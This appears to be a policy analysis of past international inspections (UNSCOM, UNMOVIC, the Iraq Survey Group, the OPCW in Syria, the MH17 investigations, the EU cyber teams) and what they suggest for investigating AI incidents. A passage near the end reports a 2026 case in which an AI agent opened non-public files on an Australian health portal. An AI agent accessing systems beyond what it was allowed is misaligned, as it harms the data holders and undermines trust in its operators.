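Iraq agreed to weapons inspections in April 1991, weeks after a coalition led by the United States had driven its army out of Kuwait. The UN Security Council made inspection a condition of the ceasefire and acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, whereas the monitors in Sri Lanka relied only on the two sides' promises. Three bodies searched Iraq for much the same weapons over the next 14 years. The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) and its successor, the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), worked for the UN, while the Iraq Survey Group worked for the United States, which set it up after the invasion of 2003.

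| | UNSCOM | UNMOVIC | Iraq Survey Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspections in Iraq | June 1991 – December 1998 | November 2002 – March 2003 | June 2003 – early 2005 |
| Authority | Security Council, Chapter VII | Security Council, Chapter VII | Military occupation |
| Who employed most staff | Their own governments | The UN | The US, British and Australian governments |
| Who paid | Iraq (frozen assets, later oil sales) and donor governments | Iraq (oil sales) | Mainly the United States |
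| Access | Any site without notice, but Iraq often obstructed it | The same rights, with usually prompt access | Anywhere the occupying forces could go safely |

### Borrowed inspectors

Resolution 687 of 3 April 1991 required Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons and all ballistic missiles with a range above 150 kilometres. UNSCOM had to find these weapons and destroy them or supervise their destruction. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) dealt with the nuclear programme.

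The UN and Iraq settled the inspectors' rights in an exchange of letters in May. Iraq first rejected the terms as an infringement of its sovereignty and signed only under heavy pressure from the Council, including an implied threat of renewed military action. The terms, quoted in UNSCOM's *United Nations Special Commission*, allowed inspectors to enter any site above or below ground without notice, whether or not Iraq had declared it. Inspectors could also copy records, interview people, photograph from the air, install monitoring equipment and take samples out of the country.

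UNSCOM began its first chemical weapons inspection on 9 June, less than ten weeks after the resolution. Much of the work, including drilling into shells full of nerve agent, required experts the UN didn't have on staff, so UNSCOM asked governments to lend them. More than 1,000 people from over 40 countries had served on inspection teams by the end of April 1997. Their governments usually paid their salaries, and UNSCOM covered travel and living costs.

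UNSCOM had no formal budget, and its chairman spent much of his time asking governments for money. It had spent almost $120 million in cash by the end of 1996, and governments had given aircraft, equipment and staff worth about twice that amount. Its finances became secure only when Iraq accepted a UN scheme for limited oil sales, which set aside 0.8% of the proceeds for the inspectors.

Borrowing staff made this fast start possible. UNMOVIC's *Observations and Lessons Learned* says many countries sent their best people at first but later offered less experienced ones. Most inspectors took part in only one or two missions. New arrivals had to spend much of their time learning about factories and officials their predecessors already knew.

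A visiting team assembled in Bahrain for a few days of training and briefings, some of them from governments that had intelligence to share. It then flew to Iraq and usually named the site to its Iraqi escorts only on arrival. The inspectors secured the site so that nobody could remove anything, then counted equipment, searched documents and took samples. National laboratories abroad analysed the samples, and in some cases only one laboratory did. UNMOVIC's *Summary of the compendium of Iraq's proscribed weapons programmes* (2006) acknowledges that UNSCOM usually kept no reference sample and did not share samples with Iraq, which disputed several of the results. Computer logs are easy to copy, so an AI mission could leave a sealed copy with each side.

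### What UNSCOM could and could not prove

In early 1999 a panel chaired by the Brazilian ambassador Celso Amorim reviewed Iraq's disarmament for the UN Security Council. The council's *Report of the First Panel* (1999) concludes that UNSCOM and the IAEA had eliminated the bulk of Iraq's banned programmes. UNSCOM had accounted for 817 of 819 imported long-range missiles. It had also supervised or certified the disposal of more than 88,000 chemical munitions, more than 600 tonnes of chemical agents and about 4,000 tonnes of the chemicals used to make them. But it could not account for 550 artillery shells filled with mustard agent, which Iraq said it had lost, or for some 500 bombs. Fourteen of the panel's 20 members came from UNSCOM and the IAEA (Springer, *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*), so the inspectors were largely assessing their own work.

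The biological programme was the biggest gap. Iraq declared in April 1991 that it had no such programme. It concealed the full programme until 1995, when Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the head of Iraq's military industries, defected to Jordan. Iraq then admitted that it had hidden weapons from the inspectors. It had also secretly destroyed many weapons, along with the records, so inspectors had to work out from fragments what had existed. For missile engines, they compared the estimated weight of the missing parts with the weight of the melted metal that Iraq showed them.

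After 1995 UNSCOM investigated more, interviewing people and searching documents and computers. Iraq increasingly had to prove that it had nothing left, which it could no longer do even where it was true. UNMOVIC's *Observations and Lessons Learned* calls this "a recipe for enduring difficulties and unending inspections". AI inspectors would face the same problem with a company that had deleted the only records of a training run, even if the run had been legal.

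Monitoring for new violations went better than accounting for old weapons. Iraq continued some banned missile projects in 1992 and 1993, but halted them once the monitoring system was working. It resumed banned missile work only between 1999 and 2002, when no inspectors were in the country. UNMOVIC made this assessment of a system it had inherited, but Hussein Kamel and other senior Iraqis also said that inspections had deterred them.

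### Antennas in the relay stations

Iraq was deceiving the inspectors, so they needed intelligence. In autumn 1991 UNSCOM set up a unit to handle secret information from governments, and the United States lent it a U-2 spy plane. Security Council resolutions asked states to help in this way. By 1996 UNSCOM was also using commercial scanners to listen to the radios of the Iraqi security forces that moved and hid weapons material. UNSCOM's leaders knew of this operation, code-named Shake the Tree.

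The United States helped collect the intercepts. It gave the relevant parts to UNSCOM's chairman, the Australian diplomat Richard Butler, and his American deputy, Charles Duelfer, and kept the rest, according to Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*. The units hiding the weapons also guarded Saddam Hussein, so the remaining intercepts were valuable to a government that wanted to attack him. In January 1999 two American newspapers, citing sources in Kofi Annan's office at the UN, reported that such information had helped the United States choose targets for its air strikes in December 1998. Scott Ritter, a former UNSCOM inspector, said that the United States had taken control of the eavesdropping in spring 1998 with Butler's approval, according to a press report carried by Global Policy Forum. A White House spokesman denied that the government had used intelligence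 gathered for UNSCOM to try to overthrow the Iraqi regime (CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*).

A second operation was much worse for UNSCOM because its chairmen apparently knew nothing about it. Gellman (1999) described it in The Washington Post that March. UNSCOM had cameras at more than 300 sites, and inspectors drove out to collect the tapes until 1996, when UNSCOM began sending the pictures to Baghdad by radio through a chain of relay stations. The American technicians who built and maintained the stations were intelligence operatives, and they hid antennas inside that could pick up the Iraqi army's microwave links. Such links use narrow beams between hilltops and are hard to intercept from aircraft or satellites. They carried ordinary military traffic of no use to UNSCOM, which one inspector said had no interest in an army corps's troop rotations.

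American officials told Gellman that they did not want their access to depend on a multinational body that might change how it worked. They had considered the risk that discovery would discredit arms inspections, but decided that discovery was unlikely. The CIA reportedly told Duelfer to keep UNSCOM's headquarters from interfering, but did not tell Butler or his Swedish predecessor, Rolf Ekéus. UNSCOM's director of operations, a US Air Force colonel, repeatedly clashed with the engineer who had designed the system, and Washington eventually recalled the colonel.

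Gellman relied on classified documents and unnamed officials, and the US government would neither confirm nor deny the story. Ekéus doubted it because Iraqi technicians often took the relay stations apart and should have found anything that did not belong there. But some UNSCOM staff had noticed unexplained bursts of radio signals when American spy planes passed overhead. British intelligence had also intercepted a message from an Iranian agent who suspected an American listening operation at the UN's Baghdad headquarters. Together, this evidence makes the story credible but not certain.

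The inspections had already ended when the press reports appeared. Iraq had banned inspections in August 1998 and monitoring in October, and UNSCOM's staff left on 16 December, just before the American and British air strikes. But the reports made it much harder for UNSCOM to return. Iraq had complained for years that the inspectors were spies and had at one point banned Americans from the teams. Now the American press was reporting that this was partly true. Russia wanted to abolish UNSCOM, and Butler, already under attack in the Security Council, said in February that he would not seek another term. The inspectors stayed out of Iraq for almost four years, partly because of the spying and partly because Iraq insisted that the Council lift economic sanctions first.

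AI inspectors may need to install devices in data centres to record what the chips are doing. A lead state that supplied both the devices and the technicians would have the same opportunity to spy that the United States had in Iraq. The host state would want its own engineers to examine each device, but they might still miss something, as Iraqi technicians apparently missed the antennas.

### Inspectors on the UN payroll

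Security Council resolution 1284 replaced UNSCOM with UNMOVIC on 17 December 1999, with China, France, Malaysia and Russia abstaining. UNMOVIC inherited UNSCOM's rights of access, but its chairman, the Swedish diplomat Hans Blix, changed how the inspectorate worked with governments. The *Organizational plan for the United Nations Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission* (2000) made most staff UN employees, whom Article 100 of the UN Charter bars from taking instructions from any government. Blix could accept experts paid by their governments only in special circumstances.

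The plan also changed how the inspectors handled intelligence. Governments could pass information only to Blix or to one office in the commission, and the commission gave none in return. Its staff could still ask questions to clarify what they had received. Amorim's panel had recommended this one-way rule in March 1999.

UNMOVIC bought most of its equipment so that it would not have to accept governments' technicians along with it, and arranged a network of laboratories to test samples. It trained all inspectors for several weeks and kept a list of people from more than 50 countries whom it could call up at short notice. Governments still provided surveillance aircraft free of charge. A College of Commissioners, made up of 16 outside experts and diplomats, reviewed each quarterly report before it went to the Council. Its members did not formally represent their governments, although some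 voiced national views.

UNMOVIC also put the people who carried out inspections and those who assessed the results in separate divisions. At UNSCOM, the same small group had done both jobs and had little time to analyse what it found. UNMOVIC planned to rotate staff between the two divisions, but once inspections began it had too few experienced people, and the divisions competed for them.

Making the inspectorate more independent reduced its expertise. By April 2000 about two-thirds of UNSCOM's professional staff had left. The Security Council had removed wording from resolution 1284 that would have explicitly allowed UNMOVIC to hire them, according to the Arms Control Association. UNMOVIC eventually kept perhaps a third of the experienced staff. The few people who have made biological weapons in bulk come from a handful of countries, so an inspectorate that needs them has to recruit from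 those countries however it pays its staff. For AI, the equivalent experts mostly work for a few companies in the United States and China, and an inspectorate would have to match their salaries or accept them on loan.

UNMOVIC had almost three years to prepare because Iraq did not let it in until November 2002. By then American forces were gathering in the region. UNMOVIC carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites before it left on 18 March 2003, according to the Arms Control Association's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003*. Iraq almost always gave prompt access, and inspectors saw no convincing evidence that it had known in advance where they were going (UNMOVIC, 2003). They found no stockpiles, but they did find that Iraq's Al Samoud 2 missile exceeded the range limit, and they had begun to oversee its destruction when they left.

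But the inspections did not shorten the list of unresolved questions, because Iraq still lacked the documents and witnesses to answer them. The United States and Britain treated the gaps as a sign of hidden weapons. Blix told the Council in early March that the remaining work would take months. The inspectors flew out eleven days later, and the invasion began the next day. The changes to UNMOVIC had made it hard to dismiss as a front for American intelligence, but they did not stop the United States from invading before the inspectors reached their conclusions.

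### The Iraq Survey Group

The United States did not invite UNMOVIC back after the invasion. In June 2003 Blix told the Council that some vehicles the United States had publicised as mobile weapons laboratories did not match anything Iraq had shown his inspectors. UNMOVIC could not assess them properly from published material alone (UNMOVIC's *SC Briefing Notes 6 June 2003* (2003)).

The Iraq Survey Group, with about 1,400 people from the United States, Britain and Australia, now took over the search for weapons. An American general commanded the group, and a special adviser to the CIA director led the search. The first adviser was David Kay, who had led nuclear inspections in Iraq in 1991, followed by Charles Duelfer, the former deputy head of UNSCOM. The group had no Security Council mandate. It worked under the authority of the occupying powers and did not need the consent of an Iraqi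 government.

The group had far better access to people than the UN had. It could interview Iraqi scientists without government minders in the room and question senior officials in American custody, including Saddam Hussein after his capture in December 2003. It also had huge quantities of captured documents to work through. But prisoners had reasons to say what their captors wanted to hear, looters had stripped many sites in the weeks after the invasion, and attacks limited where the teams could travel.

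Kay resigned in January 2004 and told the US Senate that "we were almost all wrong" about Iraq's weapons. In his final report, published that October, Duelfer concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991 and showed no sign of having resumed production. He added that Saddam Hussein wanted to be able to rebuild his weapons programmes once sanctions ended. American troops later found about 5,000 chemical munitions, but these dated from before 1991.

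The main finding was credible because it damaged the government that had paid for it. The United States had gone to war over these weapons, and finding them would have helped President George W. Bush in an election year. Instead, a month before the vote, he conceded that Iraq did not have the weapons his intelligence agencies had expected. The British prime minister, Tony Blair, made a similar admission. If the group had reported large stockpiles, many governments would probably have suspected the Americans of planting them, since no neutral inspectors were there to watch.

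But the sponsor's interest is only part of the explanation. The group's conclusion also confirmed the work of UNMOVIC, which had no stake in the war and had found no stockpiles either. The finding on Saddam Hussein's intentions, which did help the American case, met with more doubt, although it rested on the same interviews and documents. Many people who were disappointed by the main finding did not accept it. In a University of Maryland poll that October, 72% of Bush's supporters still thought that Iraq had possessed such weapons or a major programme to develop them.

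A lead state investigating one of its own AI companies would be in a similar position. Other governments would probably believe a finding that the company was at fault, but they would have much less reason to trust a report that cleared it.

### Syria's chemical weapons

On 21 August 2013, rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people in suburbs of Damascus. The United States blamed the Syrian government and threatened air strikes. Russia, Syria's ally, then negotiated an agreement with the Americans under which Syria would give up its chemical weapons. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans them, and so accepted inspections by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which checks that members comply.

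The Security Council backed the plan unanimously on 27 September in resolution 2118. The resolution threatened measures under Chapter VII if Syria broke its obligations, but imposing them would have required another resolution, which Russia could have vetoed. The convention forbids states to transfer chemical weapons to anyone, so the resolution also authorised states to take possession of, transport and destroy Syria's weapons.

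The UN and the OPCW set up a joint mission in October, headed by Sigrid Kaag, a Dutch UN official. It had bases in Damascus and Cyprus. By the end of that month, inspectors had visited 21 of the 23 sites Syria had declared. The other two were too dangerous to visit because of the civil war. Syrian personnel filmed one of them with sealed cameras that recorded their position, and the inspectors checked the footage.

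Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Destroying them there during the war was too risky, so the plan was to ship nearly all of them out through the port of Latakia.

| Task | Deadline | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Disable the production equipment | 1 November 2013 | Done by 31 October |
| Ship out the most dangerous chemicals | 31 December 2013 | The first load left on 7 January 2014 |
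| Ship out the others | 5 February 2014 | The last load left on 23 June |
| Destroy everything declared | 30 June 2014 | Finished in January 2016 |

By the end of January 2014 Syria had delivered only about 4% of the chemicals. It blamed the fighting and asked for more protective equipment for its convoys. Western governments suspected it of stalling. The joint mission could report the delay but not move the chemicals itself, because only the Syrian army could bring them through the war zone to the port. Syria agreed to a new deadline of the end of April and missed that too, although by then it had handed over more than 90%.

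### Certifying and carrying

No single state led the whole operation in Syria. Different states handled the dangerous physical tasks, and the OPCW checked the results.

| Task | Who did it |
|---|---|
| Pack the chemicals and drive them to Latakia | Syria |
| Check the cargo against Syria's declaration | OPCW inspectors |
| Carry it out by sea | A Danish-led naval group with Danish and Norwegian cargo ships |
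| Provide extra escorts | Britain, Russia and China |
| Provide a port for moving cargo between ships | Italy |
| Neutralise about 600 tonnes at sea | The United States |
| Destroy the other chemicals and treat the waste | Plants in Britain, Finland, Germany and the United States |
| Confirm the destruction | The OPCW |

The American share went to the *Cape Ray*, a cargo ship fitted with two units that break chemicals down with hot water and other reagents. Over about six weeks in the summer of 2014, its crew neutralised 581 tonnes of a sarin ingredient and about 20 tonnes of mustard agent in the Mediterranean, with OPCW inspectors on board. The ship then delivered the liquid waste to Finland and Germany.

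This arrangement avoided a weakness of the missions in East Timor and Haiti, which mostly reported on their own performance. The Danish navy had no say in judging whether Syria had complied, and the OPCW did not need ships or a chemical plant of its own. Russia could accept an American ship destroying its ally's weapons because the inspectors worked for an organisation that both countries belonged to. But each stage depended on the one before, so Danish and Norwegian ships waited at sea for weeks while the Syrian convoys were stalled.

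The task suited Denmark and Norway. Both had the right cargo ships and frigates to protect them. The job also had a clear end, since their crews would collect containers at one government-held port and leave, without fighting anyone or governing territory. The Security Council had authorized the operation, Syria had consented to it, and Russia and the United States both wanted it to succeed. For two small NATO members, it was probably an easy way to help the United States without joining another war in the Middle East.

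In October 2013 Norway refused an American request to destroy Syrian chemicals on Norwegian soil, saying it lacked the equipment and could not meet the deadline. Albania refused a similar request in November after street protests. The United States then decided to destroy the chemicals at sea. Norway was willing to risk a ship for a few months but not to host a hazardous plant. A government might similarly lend technicians to shut down a dangerous AI system abroad but refuse to store a copy of it for investigators.

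The mission removed the chemical weapons Syria had declared, but Syria had not declared everything. An OPCW team began checking the declaration in 2014 and found signs of undeclared research, production and nerve agents. In April 2017 sarin killed more than 80 people in the town of Khan Shaykhun, and a joint UN–OPCW investigation held the Syrian government responsible. Russia then vetoed the renewal of that investigation's mandate. By 2024 the OPCW had raised 26 issues with Syria's declaration and resolved only seven.

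Challenge inspections under the convention would have let inspectors visit undeclared sites, but another member state has to request one, and none ever did. After President Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, the new authorities let OPCW teams in to look for what remained. The organisation suspected that more than 100 sites might have links to the old programme, several times the number Assad had declared.

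## The Dutch-led investigation of flight MH17

In July 2014, the Netherlands took over the investigation of Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 within a week of a missile bringing the plane down over eastern Ukraine. Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation, allowed it to do so. The annex dates from 1951 and settles who investigates a crash. Air-crash investigators start with an event that nobody disputes, whereas weapons inspectors look for things a government may be hiding.

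### Who investigates a crash

The current text of the annex is *Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2024), published by the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets aviation standards. An older edition with the same main rules applied in 2014. The annex gives states roles based on their connection with the aircraft.

| Role | Which state | For MH17 |
|---|---|---|
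| State of Occurrence | Where the crash happened | Ukraine |
| State of Registry | Where the owner registered the aircraft | Malaysia |
| State of the Operator | Where the airline has its main place of business | Malaysia |
| State of Design | Home of the company that designed the aircraft | United States (Britain for the engines) |
| State of Manufacture | Home of the company that assembled it | United States (Britain for the engines) |

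The State of Occurrence can delegate all or part of its investigation. The states in the other four roles may each send an accredited representative, with advisers whom the airline or the manufacturer can propose. Representatives can examine the wreckage, suggest questions for witnesses, see all the relevant evidence and join the discussion of causes. A state that supplies information or experts on request may also send a representative, though the investigators can limit that representative to matters the state helped with.

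A state whose only connection to a crash is that its citizens died has far fewer rights in the investigation. It may send an expert to visit the scene, see facts cleared for public release and receive the final report. The Netherlands would probably have been in this position if Ukraine had not delegated the investigation to it.

Under the annex, the sole purpose of an investigation is to prevent further accidents. Investigators do not assign blame, and they must work separately from any court case. The annex also restricts the use of cockpit recordings and witness statements for other purposes, because people may say less if they expect their words to be used in court. Before publishing, the investigating state sends its draft to the participating states. If they object, it must either change the text or, if they prefer, print their comments with the report.

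### Ukraine hands over

MH17 was flying from Amsterdam to Kuala Lumpur on 17 July 2014 when it came down in territory held by Russian-backed separatists. All 298 people on board died, 196 of them Dutch, according to NL Times. Ukraine's accident bureau began an investigation, and the Dutch Safety Board, an independent public body, sent a team to Kyiv the next day.

Ukraine was in a poor position to lead the investigation. It was fighting the people who held the crash site, and its own army had Buk surface-to-air missiles, the type that observers already suspected had hit the plane. Russia's ambassador told the Security Council on 21 July that giving Ukraine the leading role would be frivolous. Ukraine's ambassador told the same meeting that his country was willing to hand that role to the Netherlands, which had suffered the greatest loss (United Nations' *Security Council Coalesces around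 Resolution 2166 (2014) on Malaysian Jet Crash* (2014)).

Ukraine handed the investigation to the Netherlands through two agreements signed on 23 and 24 July, a memorandum between the two foreign ministers and a delegation agreement between the two investigation bodies. Kyiv Post's *Ukraine, Netherlands sign memo on inquiry into MH17 crash* gives the number of Dutch victims as the official reason. The Dutch Safety Board's *Questions and answers concerning the investigation into flight MH17* also cites the flight's departure from the Netherlands. Ukraine kept the right to take part in the investigation.

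The Security Council had meanwhile adopted resolution 2166 unanimously, with Russia voting in favour. The Dutch did not strictly need the resolution for their authority to investigate, which came from Annex 13 and Ukraine's consent. It was useful because Annex 13 binds only states, and armed separatists held the wreckage. The Council demanded that the separatists give investigators immediate and unrestricted access and leave the debris alone. It also demanded an end to military activity around the site and called on all states to assist with civil and criminal investigations. But it did not invoke Chapter VII or authorise anyone to open the site by force.

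### Four months without the wreckage

On 28 July the Netherlands and Ukraine signed a treaty for an armed mission to protect the investigators. Tractatenblad's *Verdrag tussen het Koninkrijk der Nederlanden en Oekraïne inzake de internationale missie* (2014) allowed up to 700 armed personnel from the Netherlands, Australia and other countries that had lost citizens, under a Dutch head and at Dutch expense. They could use force in self-defence and to carry out their tasks. Ukraine's parliament approved the mission three days later.

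On paper, the agreement was a complete mandate for a mission under a lead state, but Ukraine could not give access to fields it did not control. The day before the signing, the Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte, had said it was unrealistic to expect an armed force to gain the upper hand in the area. Dutch and Australian experts who reached the site at the end of July went unarmed, and Rutte suspended their search on 6 August because of the fighting.

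The Dutch Safety Board's own investigators waited in two Ukrainian towns until early August and then went home without reaching the crash site, according to the timeline in the Board's *Appendices to report Crash of Malaysia Airlines flight MH17* (2015). Recovering the bodies took priority. The Dutch government also believed that people investigating the cause would be in more danger than forensic teams, relatives or journalists.

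The investigators could do a lot of their work away from the crash site. They had received the flight recorders on 22 July, and a British government laboratory read them within days. They also had radar data, satellite images and photographs, and Ukrainian investigators had briefly visited the site a few times before the handover. The preliminary report came out on 9 September, 54 days after the crash.

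A Safety Board coordinator inspected the wreckage site between late October and mid-November. A disagreement with the Ukrainians then delayed the recovery (DutchNews.nl, 2014). Recovery began on 16 November, two days after the Board signed an agreement with the emergency service. Local residents helped, as did monitors from the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, who already had access to the area. Twelve railway wagons and two trucks carried the wreckage out, and investigators later rebuilt the front of the aircraft at a Dutch air base. A second trip in spring 2015 filled eight containers with more wreckage.

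The final report appeared in October 2015, about three months after the annex's twelve-month target. Dutch Safety Board investigators concluded that a 9N314M warhead on a Buk missile had destroyed the plane. They calculated that the missile was launched from within an area of 320 square kilometres. Narrowing down the launch site or identifying who fired the missile would have required forensic work outside the Board's mandate.

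### The criminal investigation

On 7 August 2014 the Netherlands, Australia, Belgium and Ukraine agreed to set up a Joint Investigation Team for the criminal investigation, with Malaysia and the EU's judicial cooperation agency, Eurojust, also taking part (Landelijk Parket's *Joint investigation into Flight MH17* (2014)). Malaysia later became a full member. In such a team, each country's police use their powers under national law, since the team has none of its own. The agreement lets them share evidence without a formal request every time.

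| | Safety investigation | Criminal investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Led by | Dutch Safety Board | Dutch prosecutors |
| Basis | Annex 13 and Ukraine's delegation | Team agreement and national criminal law |
| Other states | Ukraine, Malaysia, United States, Britain, Australia, Russia | Australia, Belgium, Malaysia, Ukraine |
| Evidence | Recorders, radar data, wreckage | Wreckage, intercepted calls, phone records, photographs, witnesses |
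| Could accuse people | No | Yes |
| Main result | A Buk missile caused the crash | Three convictions |

The two investigations were separate but had some contact. Safety investigators attended one of the team's forensic meetings in September 2014 and gave the flight recorder data to the prosecutor in March 2015. They also left pictures of some missile fragments out of their report to avoid harming the criminal case, according to the Dutch Safety Board, although they showed those fragments to the participating states. Some contact was probably unavoidable because both groups needed the same pieces of metal.

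The criminal investigators traced the launcher's route from Russia to a field near the village of Pervomaiskyi, in separatist territory, and back. In 2018 they identified the launcher as belonging to the Russian army's 53rd Anti-Aircraft Missile Brigade.

The five countries in the team wanted an international tribunal. Malaysia put a draft resolution to the Security Council on 29 July 2015. Eleven members voted for it, Angola, China and Venezuela abstained, and Russia vetoed it. The five governments then agreed to use the Dutch courts and share the costs. The Netherlands also needed a treaty with Ukraine to support the prosecution, because the killings had happened there.

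In November 2022 a court in The Hague convicted Igor Girkin, Sergey Dubinsky and Leonid Kharchenko of murder and sentenced them to life in prison. It acquitted the fourth defendant, Oleg Pulatov. None of the four attended, and the court could not make Russia hand them over. In February 2023 the investigators said there were strong indications that President Vladimir Putin had decided to supply the missile system, but they considered the evidence too weak for a prosecution and suspended their work. Putin also has immunity in the Dutch courts while he is in office, as Радіо Свобода's *Суд визнав відповідальність Росії* explains.

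Two more bodies considered whether Russia was responsible as a state. Australia and the Netherlands took a case to the 36-state ICAO Council in March 2022. Russia stopped taking part in 2024, according to Коммерсантъ's *МИД России*. The Council found against Russia in May 2025 and issued its formal decision on 30 June. On 9 July, in a case brought by Ukraine and the Netherlands, the European Court of Human Rights also held Russia responsible for shooting down the plane.

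Russia rejects both rulings. In September 2025 it appealed the Council's decision to the International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, and filed its written case in June 2026. The Russian foreign ministry said in November that it would use the appeal to expose the investigators' bias (ПРАЙМ's *Россия в суде ООН намерена вскрыть предвзятость расследователей по MH17* (2026)).

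### Can a victim's country be fair?

Russia's main complaint is that the Netherlands was "an interested party", in the words of a foreign ministry statement quoted in TASS's *ICAO chooses to simply rubber-stamp MH17 crash investigation*. Ukraine, which supplied much of the evidence, was also an interested party.

The Dutch government had lost 196 citizens and was under great pressure to find a culprit, and its foreign minister had promised the Security Council that justice would follow. The Dutch Safety Board checked its findings against classified material from Dutch and foreign intelligence services and says the material confirms them, but outsiders can't verify that. The Board also concluded that the Netherlands had no responsibility to advise Malaysia Airlines about the route, which was convenient for its own government.

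The best answer to the charge of bias is that Russia took part in the investigation. It had supplied radar and communications data, which entitled it to an accredited representative. It sent seven people to the first progress meeting and six to each of the next two. At the second meeting, no other state had more than two. Russian experts could examine the evidence and comment on the draft report. The Dutch Safety Board also criticised Ukraine, which had chosen it to investigate, for failing to close its airspace after about 16 military aircraft were shot down there in the preceding weeks (BBC's *MH17 report*). In the criminal trial, Oleg Pulatov's lawyers could challenge the evidence, and the judges acquitted him.

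This answer is convincing on the cause of the crash. Even Almaz-Antey, the Russian company that makes the Buk, accepted in 2015 that a Buk missile had hit the plane, though it disputed the model and the launch site. The case against particular people depended more on phone calls intercepted by Ukraine's security service. Prosecutors compared these calls with phone-mast records, but this evidence leaves more room for doubt.

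The shared evidence did not persuade the Russian government. It had objected to Ukraine as leader, then to the Netherlands, and later called the ICAO Council biased. Russia would probably have rejected any lead state that reached the same result. The evidence mattered more to neutral governments, because they could see that Russia had had a chance to answer.

The Dutch waited months for the wreckage, paid for most of the early work and kept the case going for more than a decade. A country with no victims would have looked more impartial as the leader, but it probably would not have done all this.

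### Annex 13 and the Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on an Australian health statistics portal. Applying these rules to that incident would test how well they suit AI.

| Annex 13 role | Equivalent in the Medicare incident |
|---|---|
| State of Occurrence | Australia, whose government portal the agent entered |
| States of Design and Manufacture | The United States, as home of the model's developer |
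| State of the Operator | The United States again, since OpenAI was running the agent |
| State of Registry | None, because AI agents have no equivalent of the aircraft register |
| A state whose facilities the aircraft used | Whichever country hosted the servers the agent ran on |

The annex would have helped most with notification. If the State of Occurrence does not know about a serious incident, the State of the Operator must tell it with minimal delay and may not wait for complete information. The American government would have had to alert Australia's investigators directly. Instead, OpenAI waited weeks before writing to a public inbox. However, the annex binds governments, so the United States would also have needed a law requiring OpenAI to report to the American government.

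Australia would then have led the investigation. An American representative could have taken part, with OpenAI engineers as advisers, and the United States could have commented on the draft. The country hosting the servers would have had to provide any relevant information it held. If it did so at Australia's request, it could have sent a representative too, as Russia did for MH17. Australia would have had to publish the final report, whereas in 2026 it released only its recommendations.

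The threshold for a serious incident would need rewriting for AI. In aviation, a serious incident is one with a high probability of an accident, and an accident usually means death, serious injury or major damage to the aircraft. An agent that reads aggregate health statistics falls far short of that threshold, even though the same behaviour could do real harm on a hospital network.

Access to evidence is a harder problem. After most crashes the wreckage and recorders are in the country that investigates, whereas OpenAI held most of the evidence on the Medicare breach. The annex covers a similar situation, in which an aircraft flies on after an incident and lands in another country. The State of Registry or the State of the Operator must then hand over the flight recorder data on request. Applied to AI, that rule would oblige the United States to obtain the agent's transcript from OpenAI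 and send it to Australia. The rule works for airlines because national laws require recorders on board, and AI companies would need a similar duty to keep records.

Delegation alone would not have solved this. If Australia had passed the whole investigation to Britain, British investigators would have had no more right to enter OpenAI than Australian investigators had, much as the Dutch could not enter fields that Ukraine did not control. Delegating it to the United States would have made access easier but left the company's home government to judge the case.

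Partial delegation looks more promising. American officials could examine the model and transcripts on OpenAI's premises, much as a British laboratory read MH17's recorders for the Dutch. An Australian representative would be present, and Australia would keep control of the final report. Annex 13 entitles participants to copies of all relevant documents, but the representative would need supervised access instead, because anyone with a copy of the model's weights could run the model.

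The analogy is weakest when an AI agent does damage in several countries at once. Annex 13 is written for crashes with one location, and if that location can't be placed in any state's territory, the State of Registry investigates. Without a register of agents, an AI agreement would need another way to choose the lead state. The operator's home state has the best access but also the strongest reason to protect the company. It might be better to let the affected states choose a leader among themselves within a few days, and have the most heavily damaged state lead if they can't agree.

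Governments could not simply add AI to the existing annex, which covers aircraft. Even an extension to some remotely piloted aircraft, which the ICAO Council voted for in March 2024, did not apply until 26 November 2026.

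## The Lithuanian-led cyber response teams of the European Union

Governments can ask the European Union's Cyber Rapid Response Teams for help while an attacker may still be inside their networks. Twelve EU countries keep 20 to 22 specialists on call. Lithuania, which has fewer than three million people, proposed the idea in 2017 and has coordinated the project since 2018.

### Three years of preparation

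The teams belong to Permanent Structured Cooperation (PESCO), a scheme under the EU treaties in which groups of member states develop defence capabilities together. Lithuania, Croatia, Estonia, the Netherlands, Romania and Spain signed a political declaration on 25 June 2018, according to The Defense Post's *Six EU states sign declaration on PESCO cyber rapid response*. Legal experts from the participating states then worked out how a mixed team could lawfully operate in another country's networks. The Lithuanian Ministry of National Defence's *Cyber Rapid Response Teams and Mutual Assistance in Cyber Security* (2019) describes the four legal models they considered.

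Six defence ministers signed a memorandum of understanding in Zagreb on 4 March 2020. It defines the teams' legal status, roles and procedures, according to the Lithuanian Ministry of National Defence. A Dutch-led team had already gone on standby in 2019, and the first multinational team followed in early 2020. The project, which needed about ten people, took almost three years to reach full operational capability. It did so in May 2021, after an exercise that rehearsed sending a team to Dutch diplomatic missions in Lithuania and Poland.

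The members are now Austria, Belgium, Croatia, Denmark, Estonia, Italy, Latvia, Lithuania, the Netherlands, Poland, Romania and Slovenia, according to PESCO's *Cyber Rapid Response Teams and Mutual Assistance in Cyber Security (CRRT)* (2025). Finland, France, Greece and Spain are observers. The team grew from 6–8 experts in 2020 to 8–12 in 2022.

Lithuania's role is narrower than Australia's in East Timor or Kenya's in Haiti. As "lead nation" it develops the project, while another member, the Rotating Participant, runs operations for a year at a time. The country that would command a team in an emergency therefore depends on the year. Romania was the Rotating Participant in 2022 and Croatia in 2023.

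Members send civilian or military specialists in fields such as incident response, forensics and vulnerability assessment. The *Declaration of Intent* (2018) planned standby periods of six months, which have since been extended to twelve. It also said that the experts would continue working in their national incident response teams while on call, which keeps their skills current and saves members from paying idle staff.

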